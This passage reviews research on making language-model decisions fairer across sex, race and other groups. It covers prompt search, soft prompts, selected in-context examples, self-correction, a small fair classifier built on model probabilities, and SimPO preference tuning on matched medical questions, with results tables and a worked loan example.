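- **Searching for an instruction.** A language model writes a fairness instruction, sees the approval rates for women and men that result, and writes a better one, for 100 rounds.
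- **Soft prompts.** The researchers train 50 artificial tokens that go into the prompt, with a penalty for unequal rates.
- **Chosen examples.** The prompt includes cases similar to the applicant and of the same sex. The researchers set the share of favourable answers among them separately for women and men.
- **Self-correction.** The model decides 40 cases at once and, if the rates for women and men differ by more than 15 points, changes some borderline decisions.

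The parity ratio in this table is the lower of the two groups' approval rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates. The equalized odds ratio compares error rates in a similar way. All results are for the Adult census records.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no remedy | 83% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction search | 81% | 0.55 | 0.77 |
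| Mistral 7B, soft prompt | 75% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 80% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet, no remedy | 79% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet, self-correction | 73% | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Choosing examples nearly equalised Mistral's approval rates but lowered its accuracy by three points, while the soft prompt lowered accuracy by eight. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional model on 50 cases with a fairness constraint. It was 76% accurate and had a parity ratio of only 0.57. With so few labelled cases, a language model can be the better starting point, although conventional models did better in Li and colleagues' tests with full training sets.

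The methods did not all work equally well elsewhere. On records about public health insurance, self-correction lowered Claude's parity ratio from 0.77 to 0.72. Simple handwritten instructions, such as telling the model to ignore sex or to approve women slightly more often, helped some models but not others. The researchers also selected the best versions of their prompts by measuring parity on the test cases, so rates for new applicants would probably be somewhat less equal than those in the table.

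Making approval rates more equal can worsen other kinds of fairness. On a newer set of income records, chosen examples raised Mistral's parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 without reducing its accuracy, but the equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. The method also treats people differently by design. If Ellen Marsh's application listed her as a man, the model would see different examples, with a different share of approvals. Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with self-correction, which doesn't guarantee that similar people get similar decisions.

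### How much do better examples help?

Two other teams looked for prompt examples that improve fairness without giving up accuracy. In *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables*, Bhaila, Van and colleagues (2024) generated artificial census records in which income was unrelated to sex but still linked to features such as education. They combined these with real records and trained ten new tokens in a small model, Llama 2 7B, to help it predict income, so that the tokens became a compact description of the task. They then ranked the real records by how strongly each one led the small model to predict those tokens, and drew four examples from the top 100 for each prompt.

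With the larger Llama 2 13B making the decisions, the results were:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.0% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Balanced by sex and income | 74.6% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Balanced, plus a fairness instruction | 76.2% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Chosen by the new method | 75.7% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The new method cut the equal opportunity gap by almost three quarters with hardly any loss of accuracy. Balanced examples with the fairness instruction had a larger gap than the same kind of examples without it, but the results varied enough between runs that this could be chance. The test set was balanced by sex and income, so the parity gap in the real population would probably be larger.

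In *SMITE*, Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025) choose examples for 20 test cases at a time. As a stand-in for each case, they use the most similar training record of a person of the same sex, since its true answer is known. They then try different sets of examples on the 20 stand-ins and keep the set with the lowest average of the error rate and the parity gap. Working in batches lets the method take approval rates into account.

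| Model and dataset | Parity gap, no examples | Random examples | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Adult | 0.302 | 0.172 | 0.133 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, Adult | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4o-mini, COMPAS | 0.320 | 0.216 | 0.172 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, COMPAS | 0.400 | 0.216 | 0.190 |

All these gaps are between women and men. In three of the four rows, random examples account for most of the improvement. They may have helped mainly by giving the models information about the task, such as how common high incomes are, rather than by demonstrating fairness. The exception is Gemini on Adult, where only carefully selected examples helped. Accuracy was also higher in every row with chosen examples than with none, but the gaps were still 13 to 20 points.

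### Adding a small fair classifier

Xian and colleagues leave the decision to a separate program. Their method uses the language model only to estimate probabilities, and a much smaller classifier turns those into approvals. It works in four steps:

1. Remove the protected attribute from the file and ask the language model how likely the favourable outcome is.
2. Ask which group the person belongs to, once assuming the favourable outcome and once assuming the unfavourable one.
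3. Compare the resulting probabilities with labelled cases and correct them, for example by logistic regression.
4. Fit a small classifier to the corrected probabilities, using an established algorithm that limits the gap between groups.

Suppose the model gives Ellen Marsh a 70% chance of repaying. It puts the probability that she is Green at 40% if she repays and 70% if she doesn't. Multiplying these gives four numbers that add up to 1:

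| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Will repay | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| Will not repay | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 |

The classifier sees only these four numbers. Earlier theoretical work shows that, if the numbers are accurate, they are all it needs to make the most accurate decisions that satisfy statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. Under mild conditions, the best rule is also very simple.

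For statistical parity, a lender might approve anyone for whom P(repay) + 0.1 × (P(Green) − P(Blue)) is above 0.5. An applicant with a 47% chance of repaying and an 80% chance of being Green would score 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.53 and get the loan. Another, with a 53% chance of repaying and a 10% chance of being Green, would score 0.53 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.45 and be turned down. The lender never records anyone's group when it decides, but it gives a small advantage to applicants whose files suggest they are Green, and supporters of identical treatment would object to that.

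The four numbers help when labelled cases are scarce. On Adult, Xian and colleagues compared their method with fair classifiers trained on the original 97 features or on the language model's internal activations, which have 4,096 or more values. With fewer than about 1,000 labelled cases, the four numbers gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. The larger feature sets have too many values for so few people, so a classifier starts to fit chance patterns in the data.

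Beyond that point, more training cases stop improving the method's decisions because the four numbers leave out details that could help. The original features worked better with moderate amounts of data, and the activations worked best with the largest amounts. A bank with years of repayment records therefore has less reason to use the method than one that has just launched a new kind of loan.

When Xian and colleagues left out the guesses about group membership, results got worse in nearly all cases. One exception was COMPAS, probably because the model was poor at guessing race there. Another was a dataset of short biographies, where the model's predictions about a person's occupation already revealed their sex 88% of the time.

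The method shows that a model can provide the information needed for fair decisions even when its own decisions are unfair. The fairness comes from the labelled cases and the explicit limit on the gap, neither of which general alignment tuning provides.

### Preference tuning on matched medical questions

A more direct test of alignment tuning is to keep the training method and change the data. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti did this in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024) with four small models: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, and the medical models Meditron and OpenBioLLM.

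The training data started with about 1,500 medical questions that did not mention the patient's race or gender. Google's Gemini wrote a reference answer to each one, then added a randomly chosen race, ethnicity or gender to the question without changing the medical facts. The model in training answered this new version twice, and a program that compares meanings marked the one closer to the reference answer as preferred.

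The researchers trained on these pairs with a method called SimPO, which minimises

L = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)].

As before, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, |y_w| or |y_l|, so that long answers aren't penalized for having more tokens. The margin γ is how far the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Unlike direct preference optimization, SimPO doesn't use a frozen copy of the starting model, so its formula has no explicit term that keeps the model close to its original tendencies.

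The method differs from ordinary preference training mainly in using a reference answer, which makes an answer more likely to be rejected if the patient's group has changed it.

Before the training, OpenBioLLM's probability of answering yes differed by more than 15 percentage points between demographic groups in 6 of 10 questions about whether a patient needed a scan. The largest difference was 35 points. After the training, gaps shrank in all four models on questions about pain relief, referrals and scans. In a third test, on nurses' perceptions of patients, the remaining differences between groups were no larger than chance could explain. Accuracy on 500 biomedical research questions did not fall much.

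The improvement was only slightly smaller when each model acted as its own teacher, even though the reference answers then came from a biased model. The model could evidently give sound advice when the question left out the patient's group, but needed training to give the same advice when the question included it.

It isn't fully clear how the training works. Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred answer isn't necessarily fairer than the rejected one, since both may be fair or both unfair. The training could also have made the models' answers more uniform in general, which would shrink the gaps without teaching the models anything about race or gender. Training a second copy on the same questions without patient details would help settle this.

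Still, the experiment is good evidence that preference tuning can reduce unequal treatment if the training data are designed for that purpose. A lender could build similar training data from loan files with swapped names. This would not equalise approval rates across groups, because the files would still contain proxies for group membership.

### What each remedy needs

The choice of remedy depends partly on what data a company has and whether it can change the model.

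| Remedy | Cases with known outcomes | Data on people's groups | Access to the model's weights | Fairness it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-bias instruction | None | None | No | Identical treatment |
| Removing names | None | None | No | Identical treatment |
| Editing activations | None | Invented texts only | Yes | Identical treatment |
| Instruction search | About 50 | Yes, to compare rates | No | Statistical parity |
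| Soft prompt | About 50 | Yes, for training | Yes | Statistical parity |
| Self-correction | None | Yes, for each applicant | No | Statistical parity |
| Chosen examples | From 50 to tens of thousands | Yes, often for each applicant | Not for the deciding model | Mainly statistical parity |
| Small fair classifier | Hundreds or more | For training cases only | No | Parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds |
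| Matched preference tuning | None | Invented patient details only | Yes | Identical treatment |

Most customers of commercial models cannot use the three remedies that need access to the weights, although the developers could. Only the small fair classifier directly targets error rates among qualified people, and it needs data on who was qualified.

Remedies can also conflict when combined. An instruction to ignore sex works against examples that the researchers chose by sex to raise women's approval rate.

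*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026) tries to spare users this work. It deals with models that specialise in tables of data and learn a new task from examples in the input, and it adds a fairness goal during pre-training so that later predictions need no correction. This moves the choice of a fairness standard back to the developer.
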